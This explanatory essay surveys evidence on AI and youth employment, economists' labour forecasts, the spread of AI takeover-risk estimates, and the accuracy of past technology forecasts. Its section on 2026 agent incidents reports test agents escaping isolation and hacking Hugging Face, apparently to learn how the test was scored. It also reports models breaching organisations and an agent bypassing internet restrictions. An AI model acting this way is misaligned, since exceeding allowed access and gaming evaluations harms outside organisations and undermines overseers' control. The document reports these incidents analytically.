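Google economists blamed interest rates for the employment gap among young workers, according to Fortune (2026). Higher rates make firms cut back on hiring, and software companies had hired heavily when borrowing was cheap. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reply that the gap remains even when technology firms are excluded, and that it kept widening well after rates peaked. The second reply may soon stop working, because economists quoted in Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November as unemployment rate falls* (2026) expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates in December 2026 and again in January.

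Remote work is a more serious alternative explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Jobs that people can do from home are mostly done on computers, and so are the jobs most exposed to AI. In a study that looks only at AI, the effect of remote work could therefore appear to be an effect of AI. Remote work may reduce the hiring of beginners because managers find it harder to train people they rarely meet. When Lambert and Schindler put both factors in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often too small to distinguish from zero.

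Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University, also found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI (Temple University, 2026). The timing also fits remote work as a cause. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that firms began to hire relatively fewer juniors in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, so AI cannot have started the decline. AI could still have prolonged it, especially if remote work had already split office jobs into separate tasks that software could take over.

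Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for remote work and still found a gap. The disagreement may come partly from measurement. When two possible causes nearly always occur together, a statistical analysis tends to attribute more of the effect to the one measured more accurately. Researchers can observe who works from home, whereas AI exposure is an estimate of what a model could do. A weak result for AI in such an analysis therefore doesn't prove that AI had no effect.

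A more direct test is to compare firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark but no link with whether the workers' employers had adopted AI. This is evidence against AI as the main cause, at least in Denmark. It isn't conclusive, because a firm that uses AI well can take customers from one that doesn't, and the jobs then disappear at the firm without AI.

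### Workers as a whole

Nobody has found the same damage among workers as a whole. Total employment in the ADP sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The sample includes only firms that stayed open, so it somewhat overstates job growth, but national figures are consistent with its results.

In 2025 Martha Gimbel and her colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, used the government's monthly household survey to measure how fast the mix of occupations was changing. Their index is half the sum of the absolute changes in each occupation's share of employment. If clerks fell from 10% of workers to 7% and nurses rose from 5% to 8%, with other shares unchanged, the index would be 3%. Since the release of ChatGPT it had risen only slightly faster than it did when offices adopted the internet, and part of the rise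 began before ChatGPT. The index would miss job losses spread evenly across all occupations, but those would show up in total employment.

The effect may be small partly because many firms don't use AI yet. The Census Bureau surveys a large sample of American businesses about their AI use every two weeks. The share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026. It was under 4% in 2023, when the survey asked a narrower question. In an early supplement to the survey, many firms using AI said that it did tasks workers had done before, but few said that it had reduced their staff. These are shares of firms, most of which are small, so the share of workers whose employer uses AI is higher.

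On 13 July 2026 a group of economists and technology leaders warned that AI could bring "large-scale job displacement" and other risks, and urged governments, companies and the public to prepare (Bramwell, 2026, *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring 'Large-Scale Job Displacement'*). A week later Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market so far. The two statements are compatible because the group's warning was about the future.

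McCrory compared workers in occupations where people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to automate many of the tasks with workers in less exposed occupations. According to Lichtenberg, unemployment had not risen more in the exposed group. McCrory also forecast that unemployment would not be noticeably higher in a year, "at least not because of AI", a forecast that runs to July 2027. His finding contradicts his employer's chief executive, which suggests he is independent, but a company that sells AI also benefits from evidence that AI isn't putting people out of work.

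McCrory and Brynjolfsson could both be right. Official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one isn't counted under any occupation. If firms respond to AI by not hiring beginners, some of the people affected will be missing from a comparison of occupations. Others will have taken a job outside their field or gone back to university.

The unemployment rate could also be low partly because some people have given up looking for work. The American labour force shrank by about 1.04 million in the year to November 2026, according to IBTimes UK. If all of those people had been counted as unemployed instead, the rate would have been (6.9 + 1.04)/(170.5 + 1.04), or 4.6%. Even on this extreme assumption, the rate is far below 10%. Economists attribute the decline to retirements and tighter immigration, which also allow unemployment to stay low while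 employers create few jobs. AI has also created some work, because companies need builders and factory workers to build and equip data centres.

### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts of how AI would affect the American economy by 2030 and 2050. The team included researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Each person gave an overall forecast and also conditional forecasts for three scenarios of what AI could do by the end of 2030:

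- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do nearly all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

AI counted as able to do something only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%.

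The main measure of work was the labour force participation rate, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025. These are the median forecasts:

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |

(The paper's chart gives 59.1% where its text gives the economists' 59.3%.)

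Much of the expected decline is due to an ageing population rather than AI. Karger and colleagues estimate AI's part by comparing scenarios. The economists' median forecast for 2050 was 59.2% with slow progress and 55.0% with rapid progress. Across about 270 million adults, the 4.2-point difference comes to roughly 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million.

Labor force participation had already dropped to 61.8% by November 2026, lower than the superforecasters expected for 2030. Retirements and immigration can explain that drop, so falling participation is a poor leading indicator of automation unless researchers separate out the effects of age and migration.

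The economists expected unemployment of 5% in 2030, or 6% with rapid progress, compared with Amodei's 10–20%. For 2050 with rapid progress, they again expected 6%, and the AI specialists expected 8%. If 55% of adults were working or looking for work and 6% of that group were unemployed, about 52% of adults would have a job, compared with 59% now. Most economists in the survey therefore didn't expect work to end, even if machines could do most tasks better than people within five years.

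The 2030 figures are less informative than those for 2050 because they give the participation rate at the start of 2030, while the scenarios described what AI could do by the end of that year. An economist who expected rapid progress to transform employment could still forecast little change by the start of 2030, when the most capable machines might not exist yet.

The economists' opinions also varied widely around the medians. Karger and colleagues combined their full forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress and found about a one in seven chance that participation would fall below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the labour force. The sample was small and self-selected. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and only two of the 69 economists came from their list of the best-known ones.

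Karger and colleagues found that most of the variation in long-range forecasts came from the effects people expected within each of the three AI scenarios, rather than from the probabilities they gave those scenarios. This is evidence against the common view that economists and AI researchers disagree about jobs because they disagree about how good AI will become. Some of the variation could still reflect disagreement about AI, because two economists who read the same description of rapid progress may have imagined very different machines.

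## Why estimates of takeover risk differ so widely

Estimates of takeover risk run from well under 1% to near certainty, and there is no monthly count to check them against. People who give such different numbers often disagree about AI, but many are also answering different questions.

### The published figures

In December 2024 Hinton told BBC Radio 4 that the chance of an AI apocalypse was 10% to 20%, which newspapers reported as the chance of human extinction within thirty years. Amodei said at an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The table compares these figures with Yudkowsky and Soares's conditional forecast, AI Impacts' 2023 survey and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. In the survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about extinction in three differently worded questions. The tournament's organisers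 defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The survey and tournament figures are medians.

| Source | Event | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2024 | Human extinction | Within 30 years | 10–20% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods | No date | Near certain, but no figure |
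| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | No date | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same, because people cannot control AI | No date | 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI advances cause the same | Within 100 years | 5% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI causes a catastrophe | 2100 | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2.1% |

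None of these is the probability of a takeover, but Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records in competitions, did estimate it. According to a comment under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 13 of the group's members put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe happened before such AI existed. That is 66 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction, although both groups are good at short-range forecasting.

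### Extinction, disempowerment and catastrophe

A takeover could leave everyone alive. These invented cases show how the definitions differ:

| What happens | Takeover | Extinction | AI Impacts' "extinction or disempowerment" | Tournament's "catastrophe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machines rule permanently against people's wishes, but nobody dies | Yes | No | Probably | No |
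| Terrorists use AI to design a virus that kills a billion people | No | No | No | Yes |
| A dictator uses obedient AI to rule the world permanently | No | No | Arguably | No |

Amodei's "really, really badly" could cover all four. Comparing forecasts of different events can also exaggerate a disagreement. The tournament's experts estimated a probability of extinction about eight times the superforecasters' estimate, and a probability of catastrophe about six times theirs. Comparing the experts' figure for catastrophe with the superforecasters' figure for extinction would give a 32-fold difference.

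Estimates also depend on the period they cover and on whether they assume that superintelligence is built. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 15% risk over 30 years would become 33% over 75. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that anybody builds superintelligence this century, and a 95% chance that everyone dies if they do, has an overall estimate of 28.5%. She agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the danger of building it, but her overall estimate is close to Amodei's.

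Forecasters also have to make assumptions about what people will do to reduce the risk. For an asteroid, they can estimate the chance of a collision if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because making a system do what its owner wants is part of making a product that sells. One forecaster may assume that companies will carry on as they are, while another allows for future laws.

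### How the wording changes the answer

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they asked for percentages, the median answer for AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, they asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave ten examples, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median answer became 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

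Neither answer looks like a considered opinion. Odds of 1 in 30 million would make human extinction from AI a hundred times less likely than one particular person's death by lightning. Few of the graduates can have had a reason to choose either that figure or 2%. The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers might be less easily swayed because they know the subject and are used to numbers. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still divide an estimate by 600. Their survey also shows a different effect of wording. Extinction because people cannot control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it cannot be more likely than the broader category. Yet the researchers who answered the narrower question gave a median of 10% and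 a mean of 19.4%, compared with 5% and 16.2% for the broader one. Naming a cause may have made the event easier to imagine.

The reported estimate also depends on the choice between mean and median. For the broader extinction question, the mean is three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. The trend between 2022 and 2023 also varies by question. The mean probability of "extremely bad" long-run outcomes from human-level AI fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean answer to the broader extinction question rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

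Some people also adjust their estimates to account for what others think. Hinton said in 2024 that his own estimate was above 50%, but that he gave a lower one because other experts were less worried. Both are reasonable estimates of the risk, but they differ by a factor of three or more.

A middling estimate can come from uncertainty as well as from belief in a middling risk. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should answer 5.05%, the average of the two, which also has the best expected Brier score. Nearly all of that average comes from the 10% possibility, so people who are very unsure tend to give estimates that sound alarming.

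### Who gives the answers

In March 2026 Soares gave a short talk at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a discussion and questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of 70% among 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the event. The figure is high partly because the question covered extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continued unimpeded, and partly because people who attend a talk on such a book are more likely than most to be worried already.

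Professional groups are also self-selected. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful has reason to fear it. They add that the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about human extinction. Selection could also lower estimates of risk if people who fear AI avoid working on it.

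Professional background leaves much of the disagreement unexplained. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

### Eight weeks of argument

People still disagree when they answer the same carefully worded question. The tournament's participants had incentives to share their best arguments and four months to discuss their forecasts, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views.

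The Forecasting Research Institute then tried an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

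Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year.

| Median estimate | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The sceptics' arguments contributed little to the small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Because the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, the gap doesn't show how far apart experts and superforecasters usually are.

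The two groups agreed about how capable AI would become. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed people in every relevant field, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

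They also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best candidates was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average. A positive finding would raise the sceptics' estimates slightly, and a negative one would slightly lower those of the concerned group.

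The two groups' estimates were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or widespread misery. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The researchers also asked when AI would have as much power over people as people now have over other species. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

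The sceptics put the chance that AI would destroy humanity by 2100 at 0.12%, but their typical member expected machines to become the dominant power eventually. That would be a takeover if it happened against people's wishes. The 0.12% would still not include it if people survived in large numbers, because the study would not count it as a catastrophe.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the two groups disagreed about more than AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. Both are base rates, but the data on AI don't show which one applies.

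The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Differences at each step multiply, so the final estimates can be far apart. Someone who gives each of the five premises of the takeover argument a 75% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets 0.75⁵, or about 24%, while someone who gives each a 26% chance gets about 0.12%. The probabilities are invented, but the results are close to the two groups' estimates. The calculation can mislead because it leaves out other routes to takeover, and people easily forget to assume the earlier premises are true when they judge each one.

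### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such estimates are too unreliable for policy because forecasters have no good way to justify them. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low probability, but that it would apply only to present AI. Forecasters also have no tested theory to work from. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, but no such relation exists for AI.

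The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. Scoring records therefore can't make up for a lack of data or theory, because they give no reason to prefer high estimates to low ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor also imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably who was better. This overstates the difficulty, because they let the two forecast different events, so luck hides the small difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, about 80,000 would be enough, or fewer than a thousand if every event had a true probability below 1%. Their point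 about missing precedents is stronger, since nobody has even ten events like an AI takeover to practise on.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a government should not use guesses that reasonable people can reject to justify restricting people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models. They also doubt that listeners understand the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her view as optimistic because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call an estimate optimistic only if it were about a thousand times smaller.

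The main reply is that a government has to decide anyway, and its decision makes sense only if the risk is above or below some level. A doctoral researcher made a similar point in a comment on a post by Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of AI companies, saying that such probabilities matter only in relation to specific decisions. Suppose a government values avoiding extinction at $1,000 trillion, about nine years of world output:

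| Measure | Cost | Cut in the risk | Worth it if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | $10 billion | One-tenth | 0.01% |
| A long slowdown in AI development | $10 trillion | One-half | 2% |

With these invented costs, the tournament's experts and superforecasters should both support the research, although their estimates of the probability of extinction differ eightfold. Only the experts should support the slowdown. Their disagreement about the probability therefore matters mainly for expensive measures.

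The value placed on survival matters just as much. If the government also counted everyone who might ever be born, even a tiny risk could justify almost any sacrifice to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely it is that he exists. They prefer policies that help across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that policies should also work if the risk is high. He also noted that Narayanan and Kapoor confidently predict that restricting AI would probably increase the risk, which is hard to reconcile with their doubts about forecasting.

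*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities help hold forecasters accountable and can supplement scenario planning. Accountability works for predictions about AI progress, which people can score within a few years, but much less well for predictions of extinction, because nobody would be alive to score them if they came true. Sarma and colleagues think governments can prepare without agreeing on a probability, because defence planners already prepare this way for attacks they consider unlikely.

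Another option is to ask for more than one number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, while a natural estimate is one in three, the share among the sides already seen. For AI, he suggests asking separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Two people who agree completely about the evidence for catastrophe could still give probabilities of 0.1% and 25% if one saw much more evidence against it. Separate answers would show what they disagree about, though a government would still have to decide how to act given what remains unknown.

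### The agent incidents of 2026

The sceptics in the 2023 project found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. Several incidents in 2026 are relevant here. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI did not discover that its agents were probably responsible until a week after the attack ended. Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

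These incidents support the premise that training doesn't reliably give machines the goals their makers intended. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, much as an assistant might learn to seek high ratings instead of helping customers. The agents' behavior also fits a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which 82% of AI researchers said that by 2043 at least some leading systems would probably find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. But the median respondent gave less than an even chance to one of the survey's 11 traits, taking actions to gain power, and to no other.

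The incidents are much weaker evidence about lasting control. The agents ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off, and breaking into a company's systems is easier than staying there once its engineers try to remove the intruder. The tests also called for hacking, so they provide little evidence of how often an agent doing ordinary office work would hack. But containing these agents doesn't prove that people could contain more capable ones. People also hear only about incidents that somebody detects.

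Two people can see the same evidence and end up further apart in their estimates. Suppose incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening by now if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, and a 60% chance if it isn't (both numbers are invented). Someone who initially put the risk of catastrophe at 20% should move to 27%, and someone who put it at 0.12% should move to 0.18%. Both have treated the evidence correctly, but the gap between them has grown by about seven percentage points.

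An incident could also reasonably make a forecaster less worried if it made companies more careful. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was pausing training of its most capable models after another agent got around its internet restrictions. How much this should lower anyone's estimate depends on whether the new safeguards work and whether competitors adopt them.

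## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Nobody can score a forecast of machine takeover yet, but people have made long-range technology forecasts for decades, and many of the deadlines have passed. Researchers who checked them have reported success rates from 14% to 89%. Much of that range comes from differences in what they counted as a success.

### What counted as a success

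In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each innovation on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" He counted a forecast as correct if its average rating was at least "Okay", which meant that the innovation had appeared. About 45% met this standard, as Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*.

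About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. The experts gave some of their best ratings to forecasts of business use of computers and satellite broadcasts into people's homes, and some of their worst to forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright's explanation is that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend that trend.

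Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to appear. If they had given each one a 90% chance, their average Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45, which is worse than giving each a 50% chance. But they also wrote that their book did not attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, so a defender can object to scoring it at all.

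Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory used a more generous test. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), they took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast counted as entirely true if anyone in the world had fully tested the system, put it on sale or started using it by 2020.

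The average grade was 0.76. Half-true forecasts received 0.5, so the average is not the share of forecasts that came true. That share is 73% if a success needs a grade above 0.5, and 81% if 0.5 is enough. Kott and Perconti also give a figure of 89%, which includes every forecast that pointed towards a field where researchers have made significant progress and are still working, so a forecast of fusion power by 2000 would count as correct today.

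Like Albright, they found that information technology was easier to forecast. Statements about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) also judged timing. They counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened no more than 30% of the forecast's length before or after the predicted year, which is three years for a ten-year forecast. By this measure, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did.

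To see how much the tests differ, suppose someone predicted in 1995 that armies would have a robot scout vehicle in 2020. That is a 25-year forecast, so the 30% rule allows an error of 7.5 years either way, from mid-2012 to mid-2027.

| The vehicle appears in | Albright's test | Fye and colleagues' test | Kott and Perconti's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Correct | Wrong, too early | Correct |
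| 2018 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 2024 | Wrong, "not yet" | Correct | Wrong or partly correct |

An army choosing what to research mainly needs to know whether a technology will exist by a certain date, so the generous tests suit it well. But a hospital deciding whether to stop training radiologists also needs to know when the technology will arrive.

### How Mullins checked 435 forecasts

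The largest study of forecasts at least ten years ahead is Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*. Luke Muehlhauser commissioned it for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and chose 17 documents that seemed careful and serious. Mullins, an engineer whose company had also produced the study by Fye and colleagues, worked through them in four steps:

1. **Extraction.** One document only cited other people's forecasts. The other 16, published between 1964 and 2000, contained 769 forecasts.
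2. **Screening.** Each forecast needed a clear date, an identifiable method and wording specific enough to judge, and 761 qualified.
3. **Verification.** Researchers looked up whether and when each event had happened, in two independent sources if possible. They managed this for 435 forecasts.
4. **Scoring.** Mullins applied the same 30% rule as Fye and colleagues. If the forecast gave a range of dates, the event had to fall within it.

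A forecast made in 1980 about 2000 counted as correct if the event happened between 1994 and 2006, because the allowed margin was 30% of the twenty years, or six years either way.

Overall, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35%. The table leaves out two methods with only 15 forecasts between them.

| | Forecasts verified | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| **Method** | | |
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% |
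| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert sourcing | 61 | 16% |
| **Subject** | | |
| Demographics | 135 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 30% |
| Economy | 91 | 18% |
| **Years ahead** | | |
| 10 | 47 | 34% |
| 11–20 | 128 | 33% |
| More than 20 | 260 | 36% |

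The success rate hardly changed as forecasts got longer, but the rule allows larger errors in longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast can be off by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine, so forecasters' errors could triple without lowering their success rate. Fye and colleagues used the same rule and still found a steep drop in success for forecasts of more than ten years. The two studies covered different documents, which may explain much of the difference.

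The figures for methods also depend heavily on a few documents. Sixty of the 61 expert forecasts came from a 1964 RAND report by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, so the 16% describes one group of experts at one time. Some of those forecasts were hard to interpret. For example, the report predicted that by 1984 the military would be using a lightweight rocket weapon for soldiers, although American troops had carried the bazooka since 1942.

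The high score for quantitative trends depends heavily on a NASA report, *Outlook for Space*, in which 19 of 28 forecasts succeeded. Without it, the method's success rate falls from 48% to 37%, about the same as the rate for models.

Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Mullins's data don't support the claim about experts. With outliers removed, about a third of the expert forecasts had come true, whether or not at the predicted time, compared with two-thirds of those from quantitative trends.

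The success rate is also uncertain because nobody verified 326 of the 761 forecasts. The rate for all 761 would be 20% if every unverified forecast failed and 63% if every one succeeded. The unverified forecasts are unlikely to resemble the verified ones, because it is easier to check a forecast about something that governments measure, such as population, than one about a new kind of machine.

The data don't show that experts beat an uninformed guess, although Mullins concludes that every method does. A guess would succeed 21% of the time by the study's calculation, while experts succeeded in 10 of 58 cases (17%) with outliers removed. Someone who was only guessing would do as badly as these experts about 30% of the time, so the data can't settle whether the experts were better or worse than guessing. Mullins tested whether each method was clearly worse than guessing and, when it wasn't,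 took that to mean it was better. The other four methods in the table did succeed more than 21% of the time.

### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

Muehlhauser had hoped to find out how far Open Philanthropy could rely on long-range forecasts, but he learned little from the study or from earlier ones. He explains why in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*

Many forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A judge could call this correct because Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, or wrong because no machine by 2000 did well at many kinds of thinking. Even clearly worded forecasts can be hard to check. One from 1980 said that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but researchers checking it found no count for exactly that year and had to decide where a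 city ends.

The old forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration or calculate their Brier scores.

A success rate also means little without a baseline to show how hard the forecasts were. In 1980 an American government report predicted that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was close to the forecast, at about 6.1 billion. Simply adding 75 million people a year, roughly the rate of growth in the mid-1970s, would have given about 6.0 billion, which is slightly closer.

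One small study allows a comparison with chance. In 1981 researchers predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen within thirty years and that nine others would not. According to Kott and Perconti, 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably had some skill. A well-informed person might have done just as well, though.

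Forecasters also usually had little incentive to be accurate. Muehlhauser found that even the best-known forecasting exercises seem to have had no plan to check their results, and as far as he could tell, neither the forecasters nor their funders ever checked them. Forecasters who expect no one to check their forecasts have little to lose by making them more dramatic than the evidence supports.

He also criticises the 30% rule because it treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen. In 1978 forecasters predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be employed in 1990. The figure that year was 58.5%, so they were off by 3.3 percentage points. But employment had reached 55% in 1985, five years early, and the rule allows a twelve-year forecast an error of only 3.6 years, so Mullins recorded a failure.

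Economists often forecast the size of something in a given year, so the rule may partly explain why forecasts about the economy did poorly. It can't easily explain the whole result, because population forecasts have the same form and did much better.

Even with a better rule, it would be hard to tell why some forecasts were more accurate than others, because the documents differ in method, subject and date. For example, NASA's forecasters may have succeeded because they extended trends or because they knew what NASA was planning to build.

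### What experts know about the future

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, avoided many of these problems by asking precise questions and collecting the answers as probabilities. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he asked specialists about topics inside and outside their fields, such as elections, economic growth and defence spending.

In the scores that Open Philanthropy reproduces, specialists' probabilities for forecasts one or two years ahead differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average, and their forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes. For longer forecasts, mostly three to five years ahead, the figures were 16 points and 13%. On these longer questions, people forecasting outside their own field did about as well as specialists.

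Tetlock later wrote that experts' accuracy had declined "toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser checked the numbers and found the decline smaller than he had assumed. The larger problem is that the experts weren't very accurate to begin with.

Tetlock had also asked a few questions about the more distant future, and the last of the 25-year forecasts in his next study came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change. These are the average Brier scores for forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, where lower is better:

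| Question | Experts | Non-experts | Base rate for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | About 0.08 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

The last column shows the score a forecaster would get by always giving the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. Both groups beat that score on both subjects, but expertise helped only with nuclear weapons. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. Their average score worsened from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25 years.

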